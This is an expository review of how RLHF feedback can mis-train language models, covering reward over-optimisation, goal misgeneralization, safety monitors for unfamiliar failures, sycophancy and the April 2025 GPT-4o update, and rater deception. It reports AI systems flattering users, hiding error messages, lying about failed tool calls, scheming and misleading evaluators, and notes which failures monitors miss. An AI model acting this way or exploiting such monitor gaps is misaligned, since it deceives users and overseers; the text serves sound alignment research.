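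Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, measured over-optimisation on unfamiliar questions. They rewarded an 8-billion-parameter model for meeting written criteria, with a cheap language model, GPT-4o mini, as the judge. Every 20 training steps, this judge and a stronger one, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded the model's answers on a separate benchmark.

During training on medical questions, the model's benchmark score from the weaker judge rose to 72%. Its score from the stronger judge peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and was about 28% at step 600. On science questions, its score from the stronger judge fell from 67.5% to about 46%. The training reward averaged 95% or more in the later steps, so a developer who watched only the reward would have seen no sign of a problem.

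A judge that is merely stricter would give lower scores throughout, but they wouldn't fall while the other judge's scores rise. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the stronger judge's errors could change as the answers change, but they found that the answers had become more uniform and template-like, which supports their interpretation.

Their remedy is to leave out a random 30% to 50% of the criteria at each step, so that no single shortcut is rewarded every time. With this change, the science model ended near 53% instead of 46%. Stopping at the peak would have worked even better, but a developer can find the peak only with a more trustworthy judge and a set of unfamiliar questions.

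### Which new cases the theory covers

Im and Li (2024), in *On the Generalization of Preference Learning with DPO*, analyse how training on some comparisons changes the model's preference in a new case. They follow the reward margin, which is positive when training has moved the model towards the preferred answer. In a simple version with one-word answers, where only the network's last layer changes, the margin r̃ of a new case x̃ grows at a rate proportional to

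Σᵢ σ(−rᵢ) · aᵢ · ⟨g(x̃), g(xᵢ)⟩

The sum runs over the training comparisons. The factor σ(−rᵢ) is large if the model has not yet learned comparison i. When the answers are "yes" and "no", aᵢ is 2 if the new case and case i have the same correct answer and −2 if they don't. The last factor measures how similar the network's internal features are for the two cases.

Im and Li use the example of teaching a model a cautious personality. The model should answer "yes" when asked whether it would say "I prefer to play it safe". A new statement about secure, low-risk investments has similar features and the same correct answer, so its margin grows without any training on it. But suppose a new statement praises a steady winning streak at the casino. If the network places this statement near the cautious ones, training pushes the model towards answering "yes", which is wrong. If the statement's features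 are unrelated to anything in training, its margin barely changes.

The theorem gives conditions under which the model will, with high probability, rank answers correctly after a limited number of training steps. These conditions depend on how many concepts the comparisons cover and how similar the responses are in structure. But the new cases must come from the same distribution as the training comparisons, so the guarantee covers only familiar inputs.

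Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, instead ask how much improvement a given number of comparisons can support. With M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K, they prove that the average gain is at most

σ · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

Here σ is the standard deviation of the true reward across answers, and p is the share of possible answers that suit a given prompt. With 300,000 comparisons and a p of 1%, the limit is 4.2σ. Ten times as many comparisons would raise it to only 4.7σ. Allowing a KL divergence above 8.7 without more comparisons wouldn't raise the limit, but would risk over-optimisation.

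The proof assumes that the rewards of different answers are independent, so comparing two answers gives no information about a third, however similar. Feedback carries over only when an answer that people have already compared also suits a new prompt. This assumption leaves out most of what one would hope for from a pre-trained network. Even so, the predicted growth with the amount of data closely fitted experiments with real networks (R² of 97% to 99%), in which a 70-billion-parameter reward model gave the feedback instead of people.

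### When correct rewards leave the goal open

Langosco and colleagues name two conditions for goal misgeneralization. Training must be varied enough for the agent to learn skills that work elsewhere, and some other goal must coincide with the intended one in training but not in use. Both conditions are common. The second is easier to remove, at least in the game CoinRun, where placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced goal misgeneralization.

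To do this, a designer has to know which two goals training has confused. In another of their experiments, an agent learned to reach a yellow line. When it was then given a choice between a yellow gem and a red line, it went for the gem 89% of the time. The training rewards had never determined whether colour or shape mattered. More training with yellow lines wouldn't have settled this, but asking the designer about a red line could have.

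Such failures are not limited to reinforcement learning. *Goal Misgeneralization* defines them for any learning method and requires that the system be able to achieve the intended goal in the new situation, which can be difficult to check. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) points out that a wrong goal often leads to incompetent behaviour too, and that no current example conclusively shows which goal a system has learned.

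### Treating the stated reward as evidence

If a reward doesn't fully specify the goal, an agent could take this into account. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) treat the reward a designer writes as evidence about what she wants, and interpret it in light of the situations she had in mind.

In one example, a robot should reach a target quickly and prefer dirt paths to grass. The designer tests it on maps with only these terrains, but in use the robot comes across lava.

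1. The designer writes a reward w̃ · φ, where φ counts the cells of each terrain on the robot's route and w̃ gives each terrain a weight.
2. The robot works out how it would behave on the training maps with this reward, and records the average counts φ̃.
3. For each set of weights w that the designer might really have wanted, it computes how likely she was to write w̃. It assumes that designers tend to write rewards that work well in training, so this likelihood is proportional to exp(β · w · φ̃), where a higher β means a more reliable designer.
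4. Bayes' rule then gives a probability for each w:

P(w | w̃) ∝ P(w) · exp(β · w · φ̃) / Z(w)

5. The robot draws a sample of weights from these probabilities and plans the route that does best in the worst case.

P(w) is the robot's belief about w before it sees the reward. Z(w) sums the same exponential over every reward the designer could have written, so weights gain no advantage from making all behaviour look good.

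The training maps contain no lava, so the lava count in φ̃ is zero for any reward the designer could have written. The lava weight is therefore always multiplied by zero and affects neither the exponential nor Z(w). If the robot's initial beliefs treat the weights as independent, its belief about lava doesn't change. The reward it received has no penalty for lava, but the robot can't infer from this whether the designer would mind lava.

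Suppose the target is worth 10 and each dirt cell subtracts 1. A short route crosses two dirt cells and two lava cells, and a detour crosses eight dirt cells. If the robot takes the reward literally, lava counts as 0, so the short route scores 8, the detour scores 2, and the robot drives through the lava. Suppose instead that the robot considers lava weights of +5, 0 and −5 equally likely. The average is still 0, so a robot that maximised its expected reward would make the same mistake. In the worst case, the short route scores 10 − 2 − 10 = −2 and the detour still scores 2, so the cautious robot takes the detour.

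This caution depends on which lava weights the robot initially considers possible. If they were only +2, 0 and −2, the worst case for the short route would be 4, and even the cautious robot would cross the lava.

In simulations, the method reliably avoided lava when the robot had a separate signal for each terrain. It also did well when each grid cell was described by 50 raw numbers and the designer had not thought of lava. It had much more trouble when the reward relied on a classifier trained to recognise only dirt, grass and the target. The robot had to find a weighted sum of the raw numbers that led to the same behaviour as planning with the classifier's output, and estimate how uncertain those weights were.

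Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that their robot would also avoid an unexpected pot of gold. The method requires the true reward to be, at least approximately, a weighted sum of features. For a chat assistant, a designer would have to list the possible intentions behind the comparisons and describe the situations the raters had in mind, which is much harder than listing terrains.

### Asking where the reward is uncertain

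A robot that is unsure about lava could ask its designer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected such follow-up questions to be the most important use of their method, and *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) develops the method for that use.

A simple rule for collecting feedback is to have people compare pairs of answers that a reward model scores almost equally. By the Bradley-Terry formula, a reward gap of 0.2 gives 55% confidence, so people would compare that pair. A gap of 3 gives 95%, so they would not, even if the reward model was wrong. The results of LeVine and colleagues suggest that this rule would miss many errors on slightly unfamiliar answers, where the reward model was overconfident. A detector for unfamiliar answers could help, but the simple one they tried had a false positive rate of 71% at a 95% true positive rate (FPR95) on translated summaries.

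Alikhani and Hassan (2025), writing for the research institute Brookings, describe two studies that use a related loop. One model produces outputs for examples from different regions of the data. A second model scores the outputs for the desired behaviour and picks out likely failures. A labeller corrects those failures, and the first model trains on the corrections.

In the household-safety study, the model discussed hazards in photographs, such as a knife at the edge of a table. Training with 200 selected images raised its safety score from 79.95 to 82.03 out of 100. GPT-4o scored 78.65 on safety but did better than the trained model on conversational tone and on resolving the problem. In the study of respectful online content, a small model learned to write replies to offensive posts. Choosing its training examples this way gave 75.8% accuracy, compared with 65.0% for the same amount of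 data chosen at random. For posts about people of colour, a rare group in the data, the error rate fell from 52% to 30%.

The large gain in the second study supports selecting examples from rare groups. But in both studies, a stronger language model provided the labels. The results show that a small model can learn from a larger one's judgments in difficult cases. This helps only to the extent that the larger model already judges those cases as people would.

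### Catching failures that nobody trained for

Developers also use monitors, which read an assistant's conversations and flag unsafe ones. Monitors learn from labelled examples too, so they face the same problem with unfamiliar cases. Existing monitors were trained on so many kinds of failure that researchers can hardly find a new one to test them with. In *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) therefore trained their own monitors on about 85,000 conversations that excluded seven kinds of failure.

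Their basic monitor is a guard model, a language model trained to label conversations as safe or unsafe. They combined it with two detectors of unfamiliar text. One uses perplexity, which measures how poorly a language model predicts the words. The other uses Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far the guard model's internal features lie from those of safe training conversations, adjusted for how much those features normally vary. They set each threshold so that 1% of familiar safe conversations caused a false alarm. The table gives the share of failures each monitor caught, using a 9-billion-parameter model.

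| Failure | Guard model | Guard + Mahalanobis | Guard + both detectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar unsafe conversations | 90.8% | 91.3% | 91.1% |
| Jailbreaks (prompts that get around safety training) | 46.3% | 64.7% | 70.0% |
| Lying about missing or failed tools | 0.6% | 2.7% | 0.7% |
| Hiding the use of tools | 2.8% | 8.5% | 2.2% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 1.8% | 0.6% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 47.7% | 51.4% |
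| Extreme sycophancy | 49.9% | 53.8% | 59.9% |
| Trying to control the user | 82.7% | 87.8% | 89.7% |

Feng and colleagues report that the two detectors together raised average recall from 38.8% to 45.7% across familiar and unfamiliar failures. Across the seven unfamiliar kinds alone, it rose from 31% to 39%.

The result for tools shows that a model can learn the wrong lesson from correct labels. In the training data, every tool call succeeded and was labeled "safe". When a call failed in the test and the assistant told the user it had worked, the guard model classified the conversation as safe. Perplexity was also little help here, because only a few words were unusual and averaging over the whole conversation hid them.

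Using the highest score from five guard models as the alarm worked slightly worse than using a single model. The five models gave very similar scores. Such similarity could also undermine a scheme that collects human feedback only where several reward models disagree.

Detectors also flag inputs that are unfamiliar but harmless. With Mahalanobis distance added, the monitor flagged 98.4% of safe conversations translated into Swahili. This fell to 7.6% after the detector was given 20 safe Swahili examples, with no loss of average recall. The benchmark contains no unsafe Swahili conversations, so it doesn't show whether the monitor would still catch them.

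### Do larger models work out what people want?

A hopeful view is that these problems will shrink as models grow. A large language model is trained on a great deal of text about what people want and why, so a modest amount of feedback might be enough to give it the right goal, which it would then apply to new cases using its general knowledge.

Some of the evidence fits this. Larger reward models led to better gold scores in Gao and colleagues' experiments, and guard models caught more unfamiliar failures as they grew. Evaluators that reason in words may also generalise better. *Bringing Value Models Back* (2026) compares two models that predict whether a maths solution will succeed. One writes out its reasoning first, and the other only outputs a number. The reasoning model was slightly better on familiar problems, and its error was over 50% lower on a set of much harder ones. This result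 may not carry over to human preferences, because a program mostly can't check them the way it can check maths answers.

Other results count against relying on model size. Yang and colleagues repeated their science experiment with three sizes of model. Over the last 200 steps, the stronger judge's score averaged 16 points below its peak for the smallest model, 22 for the middle one and 17 for the largest. The larger models gave better answers throughout but lost about as much to over-optimisation. Gao and colleagues had also found that the gap between proxy and gold scores hardly changed when they varied the size of the model being trained. For monitors, adding detectors to a model with 1.5 billion parameters worked at least as well as using a guard model 20 times its size.

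Feng and colleagues also tested the hopeful view almost directly. They gave a written set of principles to language models that had general instruction training but no special safety training, and asked them to rate how well each conversation followed the principles. If general knowledge were enough, this method should have worked well on unfamiliar failures. It caught 14.7% of the cases of hidden tool use, more than any other method, but only 1.3% of the lies about missing or failed tools, and it did worse than the guard model on average. This was partly because the models sometimes gave safe conversations low ratings, which forced a strict threshold.

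The models in these studies were small. The largest that Yang and colleagues trained had 8 billion parameters, and the largest monitor had 32 billion. Leading assistants are probably much larger and may recognise a lie about a failed tool call more reliably.

Yet a model that can predict what people want may not act on that prediction. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers a system with one part that predicts the results of its actions and another that rates those results. If the ratings are biased, better predictions make the system more effective at pursuing the wrong goal. A larger key-collecting agent might correctly predict that the spare keys open nothing and still collect them faster than a smaller one.

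## Why can people's judgments reward something other than what they value?

A reward model could correctly predict every rater's choice, even on unfamiliar questions, and still train an assistant to behave badly, because the choices may be poor evidence of what people value. Raters may favour answers that agree with the user or sound confident. They may be unable to see or check what matters. They may also disagree with each other because their values differ. Fixing one of these problems often does not help with the others.

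### How a preference for agreement enters the reward

Suppose a user writes that antibiotics cure colds and asks which one to take. An assistant that recommends one without correcting the mistake is being sycophantic. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) work out when RLHF makes such answers more common.

They consider prompts in which the user expresses a false belief. Let A be 1 if an answer endorses the belief and 0 if it corrects it. If nothing limits what the model can learn, the RLHF objective, with its KL penalty of strength β, has an exact solution, which multiplies the starting probability of each answer by exp(r/β) and rescales the results to add up to one. (Shapira and colleagues write β for the inverse of the β used here.) It follows that

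change in the share of agreeing answers = Cov(A, exp(r/β)) / Z

Cov is the covariance and Z is the average of exp(r/β), both taken over the starting model's answers. Training increases sycophancy on a prompt exactly when the average of exp(r/β) is larger for agreeing answers than for correcting ones.

If β is large, training changes the model only a little, and exp(r/β) is close to 1 + r/β. Agreement then rises if agreeing answers have a higher mean reward than correcting answers. The difference between the two means is the mean gap.

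The gap comes from comparisons between an agreeing answer and a correcting one. If the Bradley-Terry formula describes the raters correctly, the gap is the average of log(P/(1 − P)) over these comparisons, where P is the probability that a rater picks the agreeing answer.

Suppose 30% of the starting model's answers agree with the user and the rest correct the user. When raters compare one of each, they choose the agreeing answer 62% of the time. If all agreeing answers have one reward and all correcting answers another, the agreeing reward is higher by log(0.62/0.38), or about 0.49. With β = 0.5, training multiplies the odds of an agreeing answer by about 2.7, which raises agreement from 30% to 53%. With β = 0.1, it multiplies the odds by about 134, and agreement reaches 98%.

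The result also depends on how often the model agreed before RLHF. If it agreed only 1% of the time, the same training would raise agreement to 3% or 57%. A model with good knowledge of a subject will rarely endorse a mistake about it, so RLHF would probably add more sycophancy on unfamiliar subjects.

When training is strong, the mean gap can be a wrong guide to whether agreement will rise or fall. Suppose one in ten agreeing answers is so gushing that raters prefer it to a correction only 1% of the time, while they prefer the other nine 62% of the time. The mean gap is now −0.02, so going by that figure, agreement should fall slightly. But at β = 0.5 agreement rises to 51%, because training drops the gushing answers and keeps the rest.

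Raters may favour agreement for two reasons. First, a supportive answer may feel kinder, even to a rater who doesn't share the user's belief. Shapira and colleagues cite earlier work by Sharma and others, in which answers that matched the user's beliefs were more likely to be preferred even after accounting for truthfulness and other qualities. Second, the rater may hold the same false belief and think the agreeing answer is correct, which is more likely on subjects that few raters know. Because raters may share the user's false belief, Shapira and colleagues also conjecture that feedback produces more sycophancy when the person who wrote the prompt rates the answers.

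To see how common reward gaps are, they added false beliefs to factual questions and had a model write 64 answers to each that agreed with the belief and 64 that corrected it. They then scored the answers with public reward models. On roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts, the agreeing answers had the higher mean reward. Best-of-n selection made sycophancy more common on these prompts and less common on the others, as the theory predicts. The 30% to 40% figure is not a rate of sycophantic behaviour, because they told the model to write equal numbers of each kind of answer.

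The gap was slightly more common when the user challenged the model's first answer with "Are you sure?" than when the user suggested a wrong answer. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) suggests that if people mostly ask for reconsideration when an answer is poor, a model can learn to treat the question as evidence of a mistake and give way. The study could not examine the inside of the models, so this explanation remains a guess. But it matters whenever people correct a system, because an assistant that yields to a mistaken radiologist looks the same from outside as one that accepts a valid correction.

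### A penalty on agreement

Shapira and colleagues also derive a correction to the reward. On prompts with a false belief, the designer subtracts a penalty λ from the reward of every agreeing answer:

λ = max{0, β · log(m₁/m₀)}

Here m₁ is the average of exp(r/β) among the starting model's agreeing answers, and m₀ is the same average among its correcting answers. In the simple example, the penalty is 0.49 for any β, and agreement stays at 30%. With the gushing answers added, the penalty is 0.44 at β = 0.5, although judging by the mean gap, none would be needed. The model trained with this penalty is closer in KL divergence to the ordinary RLHF result than any other model that agrees no more often than the starting model, so by this measure it keeps as much as possible of what RLHF taught.

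The penalty only prevents an increase in sycophancy, so a model that was sycophantic before RLHF stays that way. It also requires a detector that identifies when a user's belief is false and when an answer endorses it. Users often only hint at their beliefs, and on unfamiliar subjects the detector may fail to identify false ones. Training against an imperfect detector rewards answers that agree with the user in ways it misses. Calculating a separate λ for every prompt would take too much compute, so Shapira and colleagues suggest a single average penalty. They did not test it, but they cite an experiment by Papadatos and Freedman in which subtracting an agreement signal reduced sycophancy under best-of-n selection.

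### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

The update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and more recent data. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI also thought the ratings had probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. It did not report how much each change contributed.

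The person who presses thumbs-up usually wrote the prompt, and Shapira and colleagues expect this arrangement to produce more sycophancy. The case fits their conjecture but can't confirm it, because so many things changed at once.

Before release, the small group of users who tried the new version liked it, and OpenAI's standard evaluations of its behaviour showed nothing alarming. But none of the evaluations OpenAI used to decide on release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because of the positive user data, and later called this the wrong decision. The user test had much the same weakness as the new reward signal, since both relied on whether people liked the answers.

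By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. In its first public account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight. This could help where users find out later that an answer was bad. For example, someone may like hearing that their business plan is brilliant but change their mind after losing money on it. OpenAI also said it would test for sycophancy before future releases and allow concerns about behaviour to stop a launch.

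### Raters who see only part of what happened

A rater with no bias towards agreement can still reward the wrong behaviour if she can't see what the system did. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, analyse this with a simple model. Let s be what really happened, o(s) the part of it that the rater sees, and G(s) its true value to her. She judges it by

G_obs(s) = Σ B(s′ | o(s)) · G(s′)

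where the sum runs over everything that might have happened, and B(s′ | o(s)) is the probability she gives to s′ after seeing o(s). RLHF then learns G_obs, which measures how good the outcome looks to her.

In their example, an assistant has to install software and can add a command that hides error messages. Using invented figures, a successful installation is worth 7, no attempt 0, a failure with a visible error −5, and a failure with a hidden error −6. Installation succeeds half the time. An attempt that leaves errors visible is therefore worth 0.5 × 7 − 0.5 × 5 = 1 on average, and one that hides them is worth 0.5 × 7 − 0.5 × 6 = 0.5.

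After a hidden failure, the log contains nothing about the software. Suppose the rater thinks there is a 10% chance that the assistant hid an error and a 90% chance that it never tried. She values this log at −0.6, so hiding errors appears to be worth 0.5 × 7 − 0.5 × 0.6 = 3.2, and RLHF trains the assistant to hide them. She would rate the open attempt higher only if she thought a hidden error was more than 83% likely.

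Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation, in which the system makes the rater overestimate its results. The system doesn't have to intend to deceive. A suspicious rater can cause a different problem, overjustification. If a successful installation normally leaves no message and the rater takes silence to mean that the assistant did nothing, the assistant learns to produce a long log that she would rather not read.

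The paper proves that if RLHF rates a policy highest, above the truly best policy, that policy must show at least one of these two faults compared with the best one. The proof assumes that what happened completely determines what the rater sees.

More comparisons don't always help, even if the designer knows exactly what the rater believes. In the installation example, a success leaves the same log whether or not the assistant was set to hide errors, so the designer can learn only an average of the two outcomes' values from comparisons. A reward that strongly favours hiding errors fits the feedback as well as the true reward if it gives the same average.

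Lang and colleagues tried to correct for the rater's limited view in four toy cases. Ordinary RLHF failed in all four. A version given the rater's beliefs found the best policy in three, though the researchers attribute one success to luck. In practice, nobody knows a rater's beliefs exactly, and those beliefs are probably less accurate on unfamiliar tasks. For example, a person who has installed the same program many times knows what an empty log usually means, but she has to guess with a new tool.

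### Do evaluators approve more wrong answers after RLHF?

A rater who has all the evidence may still lack time to check it. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether RLHF makes wrong answers harder to spot under time pressure.

In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a text of about 5,000 tokens (word pieces) and argued for its choice. The evaluators, 35 people experienced in reading and question-answering, had three minutes to judge the answer and could consult the text. In the programming task, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run it on their own tests. No evaluator in either task knew whether an answer came from a model before or after RLHF.

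For the reading task, Wen and colleagues used two reward models in turn. One was trained on judgments of similar arguments, and the other on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare models. For the programming task, they rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests, which resembled how the students checked programs.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval (points) | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Share of wrong answers approved, before and after |
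|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | 6.0 | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward | 9.4 | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

The models' correctness hardly improved after RLHF, but the reading model's invented evidence became more convincing and its arguments more consistent. The programs became harder to read, and wrong ones often passed every test the students wrote. The evaluators used the full three minutes in both reading conditions and spent slightly longer on programs written after RLHF, so lower effort doesn't explain the result.

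The training had serious flaws, however. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found that the code cut the stories so short during training that about 86% to 88% of the reading examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward models never received the story, so they could reward an argument for sounding right but couldn't check it against the text. According to the critique, Wen and colleagues replied that they had limited the information deliberately.

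Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward model, but they used a newer language model, which reasoned before answering, and they gave both models the full story. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they went back to the shortened stories but kept the other changes, the language model learned little, but its accuracy no longer fell as the reward rose. They did not repeat the human evaluation or the other two settings. In the programming task, they found that training had cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions.

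The figures in the table are therefore weak evidence about how much ordinary RLHF misleads people. They better support what Lang and colleagues describe, because training rewarded arguments without access to the facts that would have exposed their flaws. Chandna and colleagues agree that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead, but they distinguish paid raters from users, whose feedback has already caused such problems in deployed systems.

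*Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports a similar pattern. After RLHF, more than 80% of a model's answers received the top rating for satisfaction, a 48% increase. On the Marketplace benchmark, the model also used more empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims and paltering (misleading people with literally true statements).

### Can better help for evaluators solve this?

Another AI system can help people judge answers by splitting a task into smaller parts, writing tests for a program or pointing out errors. In a debate, two systems can argue for opposite answers in front of a human judge. But Wen and colleagues noted in 2024 that most studies of such methods had not tested them on subtle, misleading errors.

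Showing evaluators the information they need can make their judgments much more accurate. In the repeated reading experiment, accuracy stayed close to chance when the stories were cut short and reached 72% when both the model and its evaluator had the full text. But the evaluator was a reward model, which can read a 5,000-token story in far less than three minutes. People would probably gain less from the full text unless they also had more time or a reliable way to find the relevant passage.

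Replacing human judges with AI brings its own problems. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, had fifteen language models choose the better of two answers and then told them, falsely, that they had chosen the other one. Nine models almost always noticed, but the other six accepted the false claim in 4% to 33% of cases. When Wu told the models their actual choice but pressed them to change it, the median model gave in 91% of the time (this figure excludes two models because of a flaw in the test). An AI judge that hears a rater's opinion first may therefore repeat it, and its agreement would then look like independent confirmation.

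An AI helper can be unfamiliar with the same material as the person it helps. For example, the guard models of Feng and colleagues missed nearly all lies about failed tools. A rater who relied on such a model would have an extra reason to approve those lies.

Lang and colleagues suggest combining many quick judgments made from a partial view with a few slower ones made from a full view, much as a panel might reread some of a radiologist's scans. The slower judgments would at least show how often the quick ones are wrong, provided that the experts can recognise the truth once they have seen everything, which they can't do for a disease that nobody has described.

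### When raters want different things

Some disagreements would remain even if every rater had full information and unlimited time. Suppose someone asks whether to tell a dying parent the whole prognosis. One answer is to tell the parent everything, another is to withhold the prognosis, and a third is to ask how much the parent wants to know. The table gives invented values for two groups of raters.

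| Answer | 55% of raters | 45% of raters | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tell everything | 10 | 0 | 5.5 |
| Ask the parent first | 8 | 8 | 8.0 |
| Keep it from them | 0 | 10 | 4.5 |

"Tell everything" wins 55% of comparisons against each of the other answers, so a reward model gives it the highest score. Yet asking first is almost as good for the larger group and much better for the smaller one. The comparisons don't record how much each answer matters to each group, and a compromise depends on that information. (The averages assume that such values can be compared between people, which is disputed.) If the shares of the two groups were reversed, "keep it from them" would win, so the assistant's advice would depend on whom the company hired as raters.

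RLHF can then turn a small majority into near-unanimity. If 60% of raters prefer one of two answers and the starting model gives each half the time, the trained model gives the preferred answer 69% of the time at β = 0.5 and 98% at β = 0.1. At the lower β, the answer preferred by the other 40% of raters appears only 2% of the time. The arithmetic is the same as for sycophancy, although here no rater has made a mistake.

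Raters can disagree even when they share the same values. In Wu's experiment, 50 people chose between pairs of AI answers and explained their choices. In 200 cases, the page where they gave their reasons showed the answer they had rejected as the one they had chosen. They missed the swap 91% of the time, and many praised the rejected answer. This suggests that people's preferences between answers are often weak, though it doesn't mean that 91% of labels are wrong, since ordinary rating involves no swaps. The same raters agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

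Weakly held preferences are probably more common on unfamiliar subjects, where people have no settled opinion. But not all disagreement comes from weak preferences. Wu cites a study in which raters' preferences diverged for systematic reasons on over 30% of examples. To tell weak preferences from systematic differences, a developer could ask the same person again later, and ask for reasons. A person who keeps changing her answer probably has no firm preference, while a stable difference between groups suggests different values.

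The usual accuracy check is poor at detecting unreliable labels. When Wu swapped 10% of the labels at random, a small reward model's accuracy fell by only 0.9 points. Swapping 16% was enough to halve the average difference between the rewards of preferred and rejected answers, though a larger model needed 33% for the same effect. Swapping 30% did much more damage when Wu chose the closest comparisons, where raters are probably least sure, than when the swaps were random.

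After the GPT-4o rollback, when ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, OpenAI acknowledged that a single assistant can't satisfy everyone and said it would let people choose between several default personalities. This makes sense for tone, and perhaps for contested advice such as what to tell a dying parent. Adapting factual answers to each user could bring sycophancy back, because an assistant that tells users what they want to hear will agree with their mistakes. Shapira and colleagues' penalty applies only where the user's belief is false, so it doesn't help with disagreements about values.

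### Is sycophancy inherent in positive preferences?

Cheng (2026), in *Via Negativa for AI Alignment*, argues that no amount of preference data can remove sycophancy. When a rater picks the better answer, she combines accuracy, tone, detail and much else into one choice, and how much each matters depends on the others and on the situation. Agreement with the user correlates with perceived quality and still shows up in these choices, so the model learns to agree. Cheng therefore recommends asking what is wrong with an answer instead. In his view, errors such as a false statement or a contradiction are separate and checkable, and each new prohibition narrows the range of acceptable answers without readmitting any that earlier ones excluded.

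This position paper reports no new experiments. Its best evidence comes from methods that learn only from negative examples. One of these matched standard reinforcement learning on maths problems by penalising wrong solutions. But that success may not carry over to advice, which is harder to check.

Shapira and colleagues found that whether training on preferences increases sycophancy depends on a measurable bias in the comparisons, so their results don't support the claim that sycophancy is unavoidable. On the 60% to 70% of prompts where agreeing answers did not score higher, selecting by the learned reward made the model less sycophantic. When the bias is present, the penalty can in theory prevent the increase while keeping the rest of the reward. Shapira and colleagues agree with Cheng that the cause lies in people's preferences, and they see their analysis as support for feedback based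 on explicit rules or AI oversight.

The two proposals are similar in practice. The penalty adds a prohibition on endorsing false beliefs to a reward that is still learned from positive preferences, and Cheng accepts that helpfulness, creativity and tone may still have to be learned from such preferences.

Negative feedback can also encourage sycophancy. A user who dislikes being corrected can press thumbs-down, and a rater who shares the user's misconception will mark the correction as an error. A list of prohibitions also fails to cover some unknown inputs, just as the robot's reward left out lava.

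In *Epistemic Traps*, Xu, Qu and colleagues (2026) also describe sycophancy as structural, but they attribute it to the model's assumptions about its feedback. A model that can't distinguish approval from accuracy treats approval as evidence that it was right, so the approval it gets for agreeing with users seems to justify more agreement. They conclude that developers should change what the model can believe about its feedback, and that changing the size of the rewards isn't enough. Developers would still need accurate feedback, because a model that can represent approval and accuracy as different still needs evidence of when they differ.

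## How can a model influence the feedback it is trained on?

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the model in training writes the answers that people compare, so their feedback depends partly on the model. By contrast, when a radiologist labels brain scans to train a classifier, her labels describe the patients. The classifier can affect which scans she sees, but not what they show.

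Raters can compare only the answers they are shown, so a model limits their feedback when it never produces certain kinds of answers. If an assistant never corrects users who think that antibiotics cure colds, raters have no chance to show that they would prefer a correction. The assistant's habits also determine which features of an answer occur together. Because a comparison records which answer raters preferred but not why, training can reinforce any feature that good answers happen to share.

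### When good answers share an irrelevant feature

Suppose an assistant answers questions about cooking, and half of its answers are careful and half are careless. By accident, every careful answer recommends the same brand of pan, and no careless answer does. Raters don't care about the brand, and they pick the careful answer over the careless one 90% of the time.

A simple reward model might score answers as

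r = w₁ · C + w₂ · B

where C is 1 for a careful answer, B is 1 for an answer that names the brand, and both are otherwise 0. In every comparison between a careful and a careless answer, the rewards differ by w₁ + w₂. The Bradley-Terry formula sets this sum to log(0.9/0.1), or about 2.2, but the data don't determine how to divide it. Giving 2.2 to care and nothing to the brand fits exactly as well as the reverse. A network may well rely on the brand, because a name is easier to detect than a correct cooking time. If each feature gets 1.1, a careless answer that names the pan scores as high as a careful one that doesn't.

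More comparisons of the same kind wouldn't help. A developer who suspected the problem could delete the brand from some careful answers and ask raters to compare the versions with and without it. If each version won half the time, w₂ would have to be zero. But the developer would first need to think of the brand, just as the designer of the agent that learned to reach a yellow line would have needed to think of separating colour from shape.

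RLHF can make the brand more common in answers even if the brand doesn't affect the reward model's scores. With β = 1, RLHF multiplies the odds of a careful answer by 9, raising the share of careful answers from 50% to 90%. The share of answers that name the pan also rises. Careful answers without the brand would score equally well, but the KL penalty favours answers that the starting model already tended to give.

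*Alignment Tampering* (Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee, 2026) showed that a language model can influence the feedback it is trained on. The researchers deliberately trained a model to use one word needlessly, and to do so more often in its better answers. During RLHF, the share of answers with this unwanted trait rose from about a fifth to nearly all, although the raters did not favour the trait itself. The paper leaves open whether ordinary training creates such links between quality and other traits. However, it cites work by Fulay and others in which reward models trained on data about truthfulness showed a political bias, which suggests that such links can arise unplanned.

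Despite its name, "alignment tampering" doesn't require intent. It does require a link between the trait and the quality of the answers. When answers with and without the trait were about equally good, choosing the highest-scoring answers didn't make the trait more common. Most of the ratings came from another language model, but people in a survey also preferred the answers with the trait, because those answers were better.

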